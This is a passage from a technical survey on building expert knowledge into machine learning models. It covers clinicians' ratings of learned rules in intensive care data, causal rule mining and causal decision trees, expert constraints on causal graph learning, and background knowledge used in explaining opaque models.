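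Each rule defines a group of patients. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco saw a summary of each group, such as its range of ages and test results, next to the same figures for all patients. They rated on a five-point scale how much being in the group lowers or raises the risk of death, without seeing how many of its members had died. Rating all 126 groups took 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the groups by average rating and by actual death rate, and used the difference between the two ranks to measure disagreement between the clinicians and the data.

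The clinicians' ratings agreed with the data for most groups, but some of the largest disagreements exposed faults in the records. One fault concerned the Glasgow coma scale, on which a low score means a patient barely responds. The clinicians expected more deaths in some low-scoring groups than the records showed. The database gave the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube because nobody could assess their responses. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one.

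The other fault involved the ratio of the oxygen in a patient's blood to the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is normally a good sign, but some rules associated it with a higher risk than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the data set contained the average, 332.6, in its place. Of the patients with a missing value, 94% had no breathing tube. A rule that required a ratio above 336.67 therefore excluded everyone with a filled-in value, and most of the patients it selected had a tube. Among patients above that threshold, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one.

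The clinicians had judged the ratio by its effect on the body, but the rules used it as a stand-in for whether a patient had a breathing tube, which the data did not record. A random forest also ranked the ratio as the most important variable for predicting death, so taking S-Classy's preferences from that forest would have prioritized a faulty variable.

When the clinicians disagreed with the data, the clinicians were sometimes wrong. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise in reasonable condition. They also underestimated the effect of high blood levels of urea nitrogen and bilirubin, which other studies had already linked to death. A large disagreement is a reason to investigate a rule, since either the data or the expert may be wrong.

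To find out how the ratings affected accuracy, Gennatas and colleagues removed the rules with the most disagreement and refitted the weights of the remaining rules. This lowered AUC on test patients from the same data set. But it raised AUC on the same patients' records after the database's managers had recoded some of the variables, and on records of new patients from the next four years. Removing all but the 53 least disputed rules, however, lowered AUC.

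The filtered models also seemed to need less training data. When the researchers trained on the old records and tested on the newer version of the database, AUC levelled off after about 400 training patients with the less disputed rules and about 800 with all the rules. This probably overstates the reduction, because the program needed the 400 patients only to set the weights. The rules, and the death rates used to identify the disputed ones, came from the much larger original data set. The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the newer version.

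In a follow-up, *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among children on ventilators. They wanted to predict whether a child would successfully come off the ventilator 12 hours later. Twenty-five clinicians rated 46 rules, which typically took them about 20 minutes. In the unit that had supplied the training data, removing the three most disputed rules lowered AUC from 0.817 to 0.814, which is not a significant difference. In a second unit, removing them raised AUC from 0.791 to 0.799.

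The improvement in the second unit was statistically significant, but Digitale and colleagues thought it was probably too small to matter for patients. They tried seven ways of using the ratings and had no separate data for choosing between them, so 0.799 is the best of several results.

The most disputed rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. In the training data, none of them came off successfully in the following 12 hours, but the clinicians rated their chances as better than average. In the second unit, 40% succeeded. The rule was indeed unreliable, but Digitale and colleagues suspected that the clinicians had rated the children's chances highly because they misread the 12 hours as a sign that doctors already considered the child ready.

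In a more recent study, results at the hospital that supplied the training data also improved after expert review. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) began with 389 rules for raising an alarm in intensive care and kept 180 after clinicians reviewed them. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events detected, rose from 0.52 to 0.56. On patients from Boston, the final system scored 0.53, while the best version of a random forest scored 0.48. Wang and colleagues did not compare the reviewed and unreviewed rules on the Boston patients, so that result does not isolate the effect of the experts.

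### Fixed constraints and penalties

Once someone removes a rule, no amount of data can bring it back. Gennatas and colleagues also tested a softer version, which keeps every rule but makes it harder for disputed rules to have much influence. The program minimises its prediction error plus the penalty

λ Σ (1 + γ |dₖ| / (sₖ + 4s_max)) cₖ².

Here cₖ is the weight of rule k, dₖ is the difference between its two ranks, sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings of it, and s_max is the largest such deviation for any rule. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and γ sets how much extra penalty a rule gets when its two ranks differ. If γ is zero, the ratings have no effect. When the clinicians disagree among themselves, the extra penalty is smaller, but by no more than 20%. A rule whose ranks differ can still have a large weight if it improves the predictions enough.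 This version, too, did better on the recoded and later records when γ was above zero, but not on the original ones.

*ESC-Rules* (Glauer, West and colleagues, 2022) uses penalties to apply knowledge from an ontology, a formal catalogue of a field's concepts and how they relate. The system predicts the results of treatments to help people stop smoking. It has 100 rules, each of which raises or lowers the prediction, and every condition in a rule has a weight between 0 and 1. If a treatment fails a condition with a weight of 0.46, for example, the rule keeps at most about 54% of its effect.

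The system penalizes long rules, as well as weights that are not close to 0 or 1. It also uses the ontology to penalize rules in which one condition makes another redundant, as "drug treatment" does with "physical treatment", or in which two conditions contradict each other. For example, "bupropion" contradicts "not a pill", because bupropion is a drug that people take as a pill. The program phases in the penalties during training so that it can learn which of two conflicting conditions to drop with the smaller loss of accuracy.

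On data from 1,198 treatment groups in clinical trials, ESC-Rules made smaller errors than a random forest, a linear model and an earlier system designed for the task, but slightly larger errors than a deep neural network. Glauer and colleagues did not include a version of ESC-Rules without the ontology penalties in this comparison, so it does not show whether the knowledge made the predictions better or worse.

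These penalties make rules coherent but not causal. One learned rule, which is consistent with the definitions of the concepts, raises the predicted success of a treatment if the trial had a competing interest involving a pharmaceutical company. This may help to predict a trial's published result, but a company's financial interest does not help people to stop smoking.

The methods therefore give the data very different powers to overrule the expert:

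| Method | What the expert supplies | What happens if the data disagree |
|---|---|---|
| GuideR | Rules, conditions, forbidden variables | The expert's choices stay |
| ABCN2 | Reasons for single examples | The reasons bind only the rules that cover those examples |
| Expert-augmented learning, hard version | Ratings of groups | The program drops the most disputed rules |
| Expert-augmented learning, soft version | Ratings of groups | Disputed rules need stronger support from the data |
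| ESC-Rules | Definitions of concepts | A rule can break a definition if this improves accuracy enough |
| S-Classy | Important variables | The program can use other variables, but may stop too early |

A hard constraint makes the rules agree with the expert even if the expert was wrong, as the forecasts based on hazard ratings show. With a soft preference, the rules can depart from what the expert said if the data contradict it. Whether this is desirable depends on why the data and the expert disagree.

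Suppose a doctor at the invented hospital is 95% sure that asthma patients die at the overall rate of 10.4%, and the only other possible rate is 5%. After seeing 100 asthma patients, 5 of whom died, the doctor should still be 74% sure of the 10.4% rate. After seeing 1,000, 50 of whom died, the doctor should almost entirely abandon that belief.

That conclusion would be right for this hospital's past patients, but the doctor's knowledge is about asthma patients who don't receive intensive care, and the records include no such patients. A soft preference works well when the disagreement is due to chance, because its influence fades as better evidence arrives. When the question can't be answered from the data, the preference should not fade, so a hard constraint is safer.

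A program cannot easily determine from the data which of these situations applies. The usual way to set a penalty's strength is to try several values and keep the one that predicts best on cases held back from training. Gennatas and colleagues warn that held-back cases from the same source as the training data contain the same misleading patterns, so with enough data this procedure will remove the experts' influence. They recommend using records from another institution instead. Even that would not help with asthma if the other hospital also sends asthma patients straight to intensive care.

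## Causal graphs and rules that estimate effects, 2015–2026

A rule can agree with every direction that an expert declares and still not predict what will happen if someone changes one of its conditions, as with the memory tests for dementia. In an example from *How do some Bayesian Network machine learned graphs compare to causal knowledge?* (Constantinou, Fenton and Neil, 2018), yellow teeth predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but whitening a smoker's teeth will not prevent cancer.

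Some researchers have therefore changed the program's search so that it scores each rule by the estimated effect of meeting its conditions, rather than by how well the rule predicts.

### The effect of a rule

The effect of a rule is the difference in outcome between cases that meet its conditions and cases that do not, averaged over the confounders. If z stands for a combination of values of the confounders, and y for the outcome, then

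effect = Σ P(z) [P(y | rule met, z) − P(y | rule not met, z)].

The program compares cases only within a group that shares the same z, then weights each comparison by that group's share of all cases. Suppose a hospital has these recovery figures, which are invented:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All patients | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

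Overall, treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones, by 20 percentage points, because doctors gave the treatment mainly to severe cases. But within both the severe and mild groups, treated patients recovered more often, by 10 points. Half of the patients are severe, so the effect is ½ × 10 + ½ × 10, or plus 10 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Knowing only the direction of the effect would not have been enough to get this answer. If an expert told the program of Altendorf and colleagues that treatment makes recovery more likely, and the model included no other cause of recovery, the program would estimate a 60% chance of recovery for both groups. It can estimate the 10-point difference only if someone names severity as a confounder.

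The table can't show that severity is one. Suppose the hospital recorded severity a week after treatment began, and side effects had made many treated patients severely ill by then. Severity would then be a result of the treatment, and comparing patients of equal severity would hide the harm. If nothing else influenced who received the treatment, the correct estimate of its effect would be minus 20 points. The figures would be the same whether severity came before the treatment or after it, so someone has to know which came first.

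Adjustment also requires each group to include both treated and untreated patients. If every severe patient had received the treatment, as every asthma patient received intensive care, there would be no untreated severe patients to compare them with.

Like the reversed asthma rule, a model based on the correct effect predicts poorly on the old records. A model that uses only treatment and predicts more recoveries among the treated has an AUC of 0.40.

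### Causal rules from matched pairs

Li, Le and colleagues (2015), in *From Observational Studies to Causal Rule Mining*, borrowed a method from medicine, the cohort study, which compares people exposed to a suspected cause with similar people who were not. Their program works as follows:

1. Find rules whose conditions have a significant positive association with an outcome.
2. For each rule, choose control variables. These are all the other variables associated with the outcome, except those that overlap with the rule's conditions in a way that makes matching impossible.
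3. Pair each case that meets the rule with one that does not but has the same values for every control variable. If there are several possible partners, choose one at random without looking at the outcomes. Discard cases with no partner.
4. Keep the rule if the pairs support it.

The last step uses only pairs in which the two cases had different outcomes. Let a be the number of pairs in which only the case that meets the rule has the outcome, and b the number in which only the other case has it. At the 95% confidence level, the program keeps the rule if

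ln(a/b) − 1.96 √(1/a + 1/b) > 0.

With a = 30 and b = 15, the left side is 0.07 and the rule passes. With a = 10 and b = 5, the ratio is the same but the left side is −0.38, so the rule fails. The matching guards against confounding by the control variables, and the test guards against chance results in small samples.

In the treatment example, the program would start with the rule "if treated, predict no recovery" and remove it because the matched pairs would not support it. But it would never test the correct rule, "if treated, predict recovery", because treatment and recovery have a negative association in the raw data. The method therefore can't find an effect that confounding has reversed.

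The program keeps only a small fraction of the rules that an ordinary search finds. In census records of 48,842 Americans, it kept 46 of 3,108 rules about high or low income. In two sets of thyroid records, it kept 30 of 39,476 rules and 21 of 56,183. Part of this reduction has nothing to do with confounding, because once a rule passes, the program discards all longer versions of it. Li and colleagues noted that so few rules may not be enough for classification, since some cases will not match any of them.

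They simulated 15 data sets from known causal graphs to check whether the remaining rules were correct. In ten of these, all the single-variable causes the program reported were correct, and in the worst case 71% were. The program found between 52% and 100% of the true causes. PC-Select, an established method, did about as well but was too slow for some larger problems.

Nobody knows the right answer for the census data, so Li and colleagues relied on common sense. Two rival methods produced 22 and 17 rules about people's native countries, while theirs produced one. They counted this in its favour because, intuitively, native country should not affect income. This is a weak test, since employers may discriminate against immigrants or fail to recognise foreign qualifications.

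The program also chooses its control variables from the data, without an expert. It can choose any variable associated with the outcome, even one that is a result of the condition under test. For example, education raises income partly by giving people access to better-paid occupations, so matching people on occupation removes that part of education's effect.

### Trees that split on causes

*Causal Decision Trees* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2015), by a related team, applied the idea to trees. In its opening example, an ordinary tree predicts recovery from a disease based on whether the patient uses the dating app Tinder. Tinder use is correlated with recovery because most users are young, and young people tend to recover.

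A causal decision tree chooses its questions with the Mantel–Haenszel test, which measures an association within groups of similar cases and then combines the results. At each branching point, the program groups cases that have the same values for the other relevant variables, using no more than ten of them. It then calculates

(|Σ (aₖdₖ − bₖcₖ)/nₖ| − ½)² / Σ Vₖ.

In group k, aₖ is the number of cases that meet the condition and have the outcome, and bₖ is the number that meet the condition but don't have the outcome. cₖ and dₖ are the same counts for cases that don't meet the condition. nₖ is the total number of cases in the group, and Vₖ is the variance of aₖ expected from chance alone. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the program splits on the variable with the highest result.

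In the treatment example, the result for treatment is 1.2, so 200 patients are too few to establish the effect. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the result is 16.2. Even then, the finished tree would not mention treatment. The program would split on severity and then on treatment, but it merges neighbouring leaves that predict the same class. Most severe patients fail to recover and most mild patients recover, with or without treatment, so merging would remove the treatment splits. Li and colleagues found this merging too aggressive in some of their simulations and turned it off there.

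On data about the Titanic, their tree first splits passengers by sex, then splits the women by whether they travelled in third class. They also built a data set of ten unrelated random variables. C4.5 grew a tree from it, but their program returned none.

They then simulated 50 data sets of 10,000 cases each. The trees contained an average of 77% to 94% of the variables directly linked to the outcome, depending on the number of variables. The PC algorithm, a standard method for learning causal graphs, found 75% to 94%. However, the researchers counted both causes and effects of the outcome as correct, so a tree could score well by splitting on effects. They also did not report how many unrelated variables the trees contained.

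Li and colleagues chose not to judge causal discoveries by classification accuracy, because a tree can classify every case correctly without containing any causes. They presented the trees as a source of hypotheses for later studies and expected some of the hypotheses to be false.

### Reliable causal rules

Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken (2020), in *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules*, gave the expert a clearer role. The user divides the variables into those that rules may contain and those to adjust for. The formula for the effect of a rule is then correct for every possible rule if:

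- the outcome does not influence any variable that rules may contain;
- the variables in rules do not influence the variables to adjust for;
- the variables in rules do not influence each other;
- no unrecorded variable has a direct causal link with a variable in the rules.

An expert can use this list without drawing a complete causal graph. Smoking leaves tar in the lungs, for example, so rules may contain smoking or tar but not both. Smoking may also affect blood pressure, so the program should not adjust for blood pressure. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledged that the third condition is a strong assumption when there are many variables.

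Another difficulty is that a rule with a threshold, such as "dose of at least 450", does not specify which dose a patient would take. The formula assumes that doses above the threshold will occur in the same proportions as they already do among similar patients. If most of these patients now take 450 and a new policy gives everyone 900, the estimate no longer applies.

To guard against small samples, the program lowers the estimated effect in each group by

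β/(2√n₁) + β/(2√n₀),

where n₁ is the number of cases in the group that meet the rule, n₀ is the number that do not, and β sets the degree of caution. It also adds one imaginary case of each kind to every group, so that no count is zero. With β = 2, the value used in the experiments, the treatment example gets a score of minus 25 points instead of plus 10. With 20,000 patients in the same proportions, the score is plus 7. A rule that seems very effective in a handful of cases will therefore rank below a more modest one with better evidence.

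The search can be guaranteed to find the highest-scoring rule. For each unfinished rule, the program calculates the best score that any longer version could reach if the added conditions excluded every case without the outcome. If that score is lower than the best found so far, the program discards the rule and all its extensions.

Budhathoki and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with one confounder and six variables that rules could use, only one of which affected the outcome. They drew 100 samples at each of many sizes between 100 and 3,000 cases. Rules chosen by the cautious score had true effects closer to the best possible than rules chosen by the same estimate without the deduction. The cautious score also found the single correct rule more often than two standard scores, particularly in small samples. Neither standard score adjusted for the confounder or included the deduction,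 so this comparison does not show how much each feature helped.

Their main example with real data, the Titanic again, does not test the adjustment either, because they decided that none of the recorded variables was a confounder and the program therefore adjusted for nothing. They used domain knowledge only to leave out two variables. These were titles such as "Mrs", which follow from a passenger's sex, and fares, which they took to determine class. The best rule described women in first or second class, with a score of 0.576 for survival.

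### What an expert's arrows are worth

A causal graph can show which variables to adjust for, because a confounder has a path of arrows to both the condition and the outcome. Programs can learn such graphs from data, but even unlimited data can leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. For example, the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C, and A ← B → C are all consistent with data in which A and C are associated overall but not among cases with the same value of B. An expert who knows that A causes B can rule out the last two.

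Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu (2023), in *Evaluation of Induced Expert Knowledge in Causal Structure Learning by NOTEARS*, measured how much one such fact improves a graph. NOTEARS is a program that gives every possible arrow a weight and adjusts all the weights together to fit the data, under a condition that rules out cycles. The researchers used it to learn a graph, chose one of the graph's mistakes at random, and added the correct answer as a constraint. The constraint kept the arrow's weight above a threshold if the arrow was known to exist, or below it if the arrow was known to be absent. They then ran the program again with this and all earlier constraints.

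They did this for 160 simulated graphs with 10 or 20 variables, and counted errors as the number of arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. Supplying a true arrow reduced the errors by 0.071 per variable, or about 1.4 errors in a graph of 20 variables. Supplying the true absence of an arrow reduced them by 0.032 per variable, or about 0.6. An absence is less informative because if A does not cause B, B may still cause A.

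On average, each fact improved the graph no more than changing the one wrong arrow by hand would have, although Chowdhury and colleagues had expected it to correct other mistakes as well. Constraints that repeated what the program had already found did not make the graph worse.

They also used measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human cells, for which biologists broadly agree on 20 arrows. Each supplied arrow raised the share of these 20 that the program found by 2 percentage points. One extra arrow would have raised it by 5 points if nothing else had changed, so the program must have lost some correct arrows elsewhere or sometimes failed to satisfy the constraint.

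*The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning* (Constantinou, Guo and Kitson, 2021) compared more kinds of knowledge. The researchers generated between 100 and a million cases from each of six published networks, which had 8 to 109 variables. They gave four learning programs randomly chosen facts from the true graph and measured how closely the learned graphs matched it.

When the programs received the same proportion of facts, directed links helped most, followed by an initial graph for the program to revise, and then undirected links. Forbidden links and partial time orders, which specify that some variables come later than others, helped much less, partly because a graph has so many absent links. The Alarm network, for example, has 37 variables and 46 directed links, but 620 pairs of variables have no link. A list of 23 forbidden links covers less than 4% of those pairs.

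Most kinds of expert knowledge helped less as the data grew, as in Towell and Shavlik's experiments with neural networks. Forbidden links and time orders were exceptions, because with more data the programs added more arrows, including more false ones that these constraints could prevent.

When data were limited, fixing half of the true arrows in place worked better than starting from the complete true graph and letting the program revise it. The programs had moved away from a perfect starting point because a wrong graph scored higher on the small sample. The score was the Bayesian information criterion,

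BIC = LL − ½ p log₂ N,

where LL measures how well the graph fits the data, p is the number of probabilities to estimate, and N is the number of cases. Correct constraints often lowered this score even as they made the graph more accurate, especially in small samples. A user who compared the two graphs by BIC might well reject the one that the expert had improved.

The constraints also did not generally save computing time, although they reduced the number of possible graphs. Partial time orders made learning considerably slower, because the program had to check indirect as well as direct causes in every graph it evaluated.

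### Worse fit and better predictions

Experts can also draw the whole graph. In 2018, Constantinou and colleagues compared four published expert graphs with graphs that 14 learning programs produced for the same variables. The experts did not see a fitting score, and the programs received no expert knowledge.

| Subject | Outcome of interest | Variables | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients leaving secure psychiatric services | Violence within 6 months | 52 | 386 |
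| Released prisoners | Violent reoffending within 5 years | 56 | 953 |
| Football teams | League points next season | 17 | 300 |
| Rented housing in London | Annual profit | 27 | 1,000–25,000 (simulated) |

The learned graphs had much higher fitting scores, but the expert graphs predicted the outcomes of interest more accurately. Constantinou and colleagues attributed this to the small samples, which distort the fitting score and so lead programs towards the wrong graph. With 386 patients and 52 variables, many combinations of values never occur.

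This is some of the more direct evidence that causal knowledge can make a model more accurate as well as more acceptable. But the comparison favoured the experts in one respect, because they built each graph around a particular outcome, whereas the programs had to fit all the variables without prioritising that outcome. A learning program designed to predict violence might have done better. The researchers also ran all 14 programs on their default settings, and in the housing example the experts could derive the graph from known tax rules.

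### When the expert is wrong

Neither experiment with supplied arrows tested mistaken knowledge, because the researchers took every constraint from a graph they treated as true. Constantinou and colleagues acknowledged in the 2021 study that this probably exaggerates the benefit. They also noted that using clean simulated data biases the result the other way, because programs learn better from it than from real records and so need less help.

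Required and forbidden arrows are hard constraints, so the program must follow them even when the data contradict them, and one mistake can cause others. Suppose the true graph is A → B → C and the expert insists that C causes A. A causal graph can't contain a cycle, so the program has to remove or reverse at least one of the correct arrows, and more data won't fix the error. If the program treats the expert's graph only as a starting point, it can correct the expert's mistakes, but with little data it may also change parts that were right. The choice between hard constraints and a starting point also arises when the arrows come from a language model instead of a person.

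Errors in a graph matter most when they change what the program adjusts for, and more data will not correct them. In the treatment example, if the expert omits severity or wrongly believes that the treatment causes it, the program estimates a harm of 20 points instead of a benefit of 10. If severity really is a result of the treatment and the expert calls severity a confounder, the program makes a harmful treatment look helpful.

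Listing every variable that might matter is not a safe alternative, because some may be results of the treatment, and even harmless ones divide the cases into ever smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 groups, so the 14,199 patients in the pneumonia records would average only 14 per group, and many groups would lack patients of one kind or the other.

An expert may also be more certain of an effect than of any single arrow. Suppose a randomised trial on similar patients found that the treatment raises recovery by about 10 points. The graph in which treatment causes severity implies a fall of 20 points, so the trial would be a good reason to reject that graph, even though the two graphs fit the hospital's records equally well.

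## Fitting explanations of opaque models to domain knowledge, 2019–2026

Neural networks and random forests are hard to inspect, so users often rely on a second program that explains their predictions, commonly as rules. Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, distinguish between giving expert knowledge to the model, which can change its predictions, and giving it to the explanation program, which changes only the description that users see.

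Suppose a network has learned from the pneumonia records that asthma lowers the risk of death. If doctors constrain the network so that asthma can't lower the predicted risk, its predictions for asthma patients will change. If they only keep the explanation from listing asthma as a reason for low risk, the network will still rate these patients as low risk, and the explanation will include another reason, such as normal blood pressure. The doctors will find this explanation more convincing, so they are less likely to notice the problem.

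The main objection to fitting explanations to expert knowledge is that an explanation may agree with experts only because it has become less faithful, meaning that it describes less accurately what the model computes. Beckh and colleagues point out that an explanation can make a model seem more understandable without being correct. There is usually no right answer to compare an explanation with, because nobody knows how the model reaches its decisions. Expert approval doesn't show that an explanation is correct either, since experts may simply favour familiar rules.

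Editing away disagreements also discards useful information. For example, conflicts between clinicians' ratings and learned rules exposed faults in the intensive care records.

### Correcting the graph inside a neural network

Russo and Toni (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, let experts change the model itself. Their method uses an existing type of network called CASTLE, which has a separate part for each variable in the table, including the outcome. Each part predicts its own variable from the others. The strength of the link from variable i to variable k is

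wᵢₖ = √(Σⱼ θᵢⱼₖ²),

where θᵢⱼₖ is the weight from i to unit j in the first layer of the part that predicts k. Training also penalises cycles among these links, using the same condition as NOTEARS. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from i to k if wᵢₖ is larger than wₖᵢ and also exceeds a threshold.
2. Show the graph to experts, who can delete arrows or change the threshold.
3. Set the first-layer weights to zero wherever the graph has no arrow, and train the network again.
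4. Repeat until the experts accept the graph.

After this, a variable can affect the predicted outcome only if the graph has an arrow from it to the outcome, so the faithfulness objection does not apply to the choice of variables. However, the arrows do not show whether a variable raises or lowers the risk. A doctor would keep an arrow from asthma to death because asthma does affect the risk, but the network could still learn that asthma lowers it. If the doctor deleted the arrow, other variables might act as stand-ins for asthma.

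Russo and Toni tested the method on four public data sets, using their own common-sense assumptions in place of expert knowledge. One task was to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The first graph contained arrows from income to age and sex, although income cannot affect either. They deleted all 16 arrows into age, sex, race and native country. In a separate test, they applied a longer list of assumptions from the start, without a threshold.

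| Network | Arrows | AUC with 1,000 people | AUC with 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 210 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Common-sense assumptions only | 116 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Threshold only | 46 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Threshold, then corrections | 30 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The large gain came from the threshold, which Russo and Toni chose by trying 10 to 15 values and keeping the one that gave the best predictions. Human knowledge made almost no difference to accuracy. The corrections had little chance of changing the income predictions, because the deleted arrows pointed to variables other than income. The experiment still shows that people can remove absurd arrows from the graph without losing accuracy.

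Removing the arrow from income to age also had the odd side effect of preventing the final network from using age to predict income. The program draws an arrow only in the stronger direction, and experts can delete arrows but not require new ones, so Russo and Toni's deletion left no arrow between the two. Most people would have wanted to reverse the arrow instead.

On the other data sets, Russo and Toni tested only the threshold. For California house prices, it reduced the mean squared error from 7.05 to 2.94 with 100 training examples, but raised it from 0.66 to 1.02 with 20,000. The unrestricted network was erratic on this task, with a larger error after 5,000 examples than after 500, so a weak baseline probably explains some of the improvement.

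### Excluding impossible cases

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model unchanged and uses background knowledge only in the explanation. It defines an explanation as a set of the case's values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed.

In one of their examples, a rule list predicts a low income for anyone who dropped out of school or works in a service job. Otherwise, it predicts a high income for married husbands and married wives, and a low income for everyone else. For a married husband who finished high school and works in sales, the explanation of the prediction needs four values: his education, his occupation, his marital status and the fact that he is a husband. It can't omit his marital status, because the list would predict a low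 income for an unmarried husband. The background rule "if husband, then married" excludes that impossible case, so an explanation that uses the rule needs only the other three values.

In general, a set of variables X explains why the model τ predicts class c for a case v if

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and φ(x) is true, then τ(x) = c.

Here φ(x) means that x satisfies all the background rules. A logic solver checks this statement for every combination of values, so the result is a proof rather than an estimate from samples.

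Background rules can only shorten such explanations. If a set of values guarantees the prediction for all combinations of the other values, it also guarantees it for the combinations the rules allow, and some of the values may no longer be needed. The rules can only lengthen explanations of what would have to change to get a different prediction. Changing the man's marital status is enough to reverse his prediction without the rule about husbands, but with the rule, the value "husband" must change too. The longer explanation is more useful because it describes someone who could exist.

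The program learns the background rules from the data by treating each variable in turn as the class to predict. It keeps rules of up to five conditions that have no exceptions in the training data. On average, more than 98% of new cases agreed with each rule. Yu and colleagues applied the rules to decision lists, boosted trees and neural networks trained on 62 versions of 24 data sets. The table gives the average number of variables in the smallest explanation for the neural networks on four of the data sets.

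| Data set | Why this prediction? Without rules | With rules | What would change it? Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

The models did not change, so their accuracy stayed the same. Yu and colleagues did not test whether people understood the shorter explanations better.

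They also checked explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, three popular programs that estimate which values matter by sampling the model's predictions. SHAP did best. On most data sets, about 40% of its explanations were correct when every combination of values counted, and about 80% were correct when the rules excluded impossible combinations. The explanations were the same in both tests, so the rise came from discarding counterexamples that the rules forbid. Even then, many explanations were wrong, although no expert had edited them to fit background knowledge.

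The faithfulness objection largely does not apply to the method of Yu and colleagues, because its explanations are true statements about the model's predictions for all cases that satisfy the rules. But an explanation can mention a variable that the model does not use. Suppose the invented hospital's records include treatment, and a model ignores asthma but predicts survival for everyone in intensive care. Every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, so the program could extract the rule "if asthma, then intensive care". It could then give the patient's asthma as the only reason for a prediction of survival.

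This explanation would become false if the hospital stopped sending asthma patients to intensive care. Yu and colleagues partly address this with a procedure that lists the background rules an explanation depends on. A doctor who saw the rule about intensive care could recognise it as hospital policy and reject it. The method also assumes that the case satisfies the rules. If a clerk recorded a man as both unmarried and a husband, those two values would count as a proof of any prediction, because the rules imply that no such person exists.

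### Checking rules for conflict and redundancy

A similar logical check can reveal problems in rule sets, which people often assume need no further explanation. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) defines two rules as conflicting if they predict different classes and some possible case satisfies both. A solver tests whether both rules' conditions can hold together, given the background knowledge. For example, a rule for people who weigh over 80 can conflict with one for people who weigh under 85, but a rule for people who weigh over 90 can't.

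The solver can also find redundant conditions, whose removal would not change which cases the rules for that class cover. If a rule set has no conflicts and a rule has no redundant conditions, the rule's conditions are already an explanation as Yu and colleagues define it. Otherwise, a reader has to work out how the other rules affect the prediction, which can be too hard to do by hand.

Siala and colleagues found many conflicts in rule sets from two widely used programs, Orange and Boomer. About half of the pairs of Orange rules that predicted different classes conflicted. For Boomer, the figure was 99%, which is unsurprising because Boomer combines many overlapping rules to make accurate predictions. They also compared Anchor's explanations for different people. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs with different predictions conflicted, depending on the model and data set. When two of these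 explanations conflict, at least one does not guarantee its prediction.

The background knowledge in these experiments only kept values coherent, for example by stating that a length of 17 is not above 30. Knowledge from experts would rule out more cases, so it could only reduce the number of conflicts. The checks do not alter the rules or explanations, so they cannot make them less faithful. They also do not test whether a rule makes causal sense. For example, the rule "if asthma, predict survival" would pass if no rule that predicts death covered any asthma patients.

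### Choosing which cases an explanation uses

Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, used expert knowledge to improve explanations from a program called LORE. To explain one prediction, LORE creates artificial cases similar to the original, classifies them with the opaque model, and trains a small decision tree on the results. The path that the original case follows through the tree becomes the explanation. LORE normally changes variables without regard to how they are related, so many of the artificial cases are unrealistic.

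The researchers tried this on two random forests, one that predicted COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces and one that classified fishing boats' movements as, for example, trawling or lying at anchor. They imposed hard constraints, such as requiring that a boat's median speed not be below its minimum speed. Like the background rules of Yu and colleagues, these constraints only exclude impossible cases.

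They also used soft constraints, which make the program change some variables more often than others. For the boats, the program chose these variables using decision trees trained on the correct labels, not on the forest's predictions. If the forest used a variable that those trees did not, the program would rarely change it, and the explanation might leave it out. The forest classified 98% of the boat movements correctly, but may have used different variables from those trees. The soft constraints are therefore open to the faithfulness objection in a way that the hard ones are not.

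For one boat, the constraints reduced LORE's tree from 153 leaves to 3, and from nine variables to two. The smaller tree is easier to read, but it may be small partly because the artificial cases were so alike. Their average distance from the original case was 2.2, compared with 119 when the program changed variables at random. Cappuccio and colleagues compared the trees' sizes but not how often each agreed with the forest, so it is unclear whether the smaller trees agreed less often.

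Cappuccio and colleagues had expected more realistic cases to produce better explanations, but they concluded that the rules were often inadequate whichever method generated the cases. One rule predicted the second-highest level of COVID-19 only because two earlier weeks had not been at particular levels. They attributed the problem to the way LORE searches for a few conditions that separate the classes, which does not account for how one week leads to the next.

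### Justifying a prediction without looking at the model

The faithfulness objection applies most strongly to methods that justify a prediction independently of how the model made it. *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) extends a method that defends predictions by citing past cases, much as a lawyer cites precedents. In the paper's example, a classifier labels an attack with 10 casualties and a sophisticated weapon as terrorism. The method cites an earlier terrorist attack with 5 casualties and a simple weapon.

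An imagined opponent objects that a sophisticated weapon suggests a targeted assassination. The program can reply that the higher number of casualties compensates for this, based on an expert's preference, such as that four or more casualties matter more than the weapon. Experts can also add exceptions, such as for extremely sophisticated weapons, and exceptions to those exceptions.

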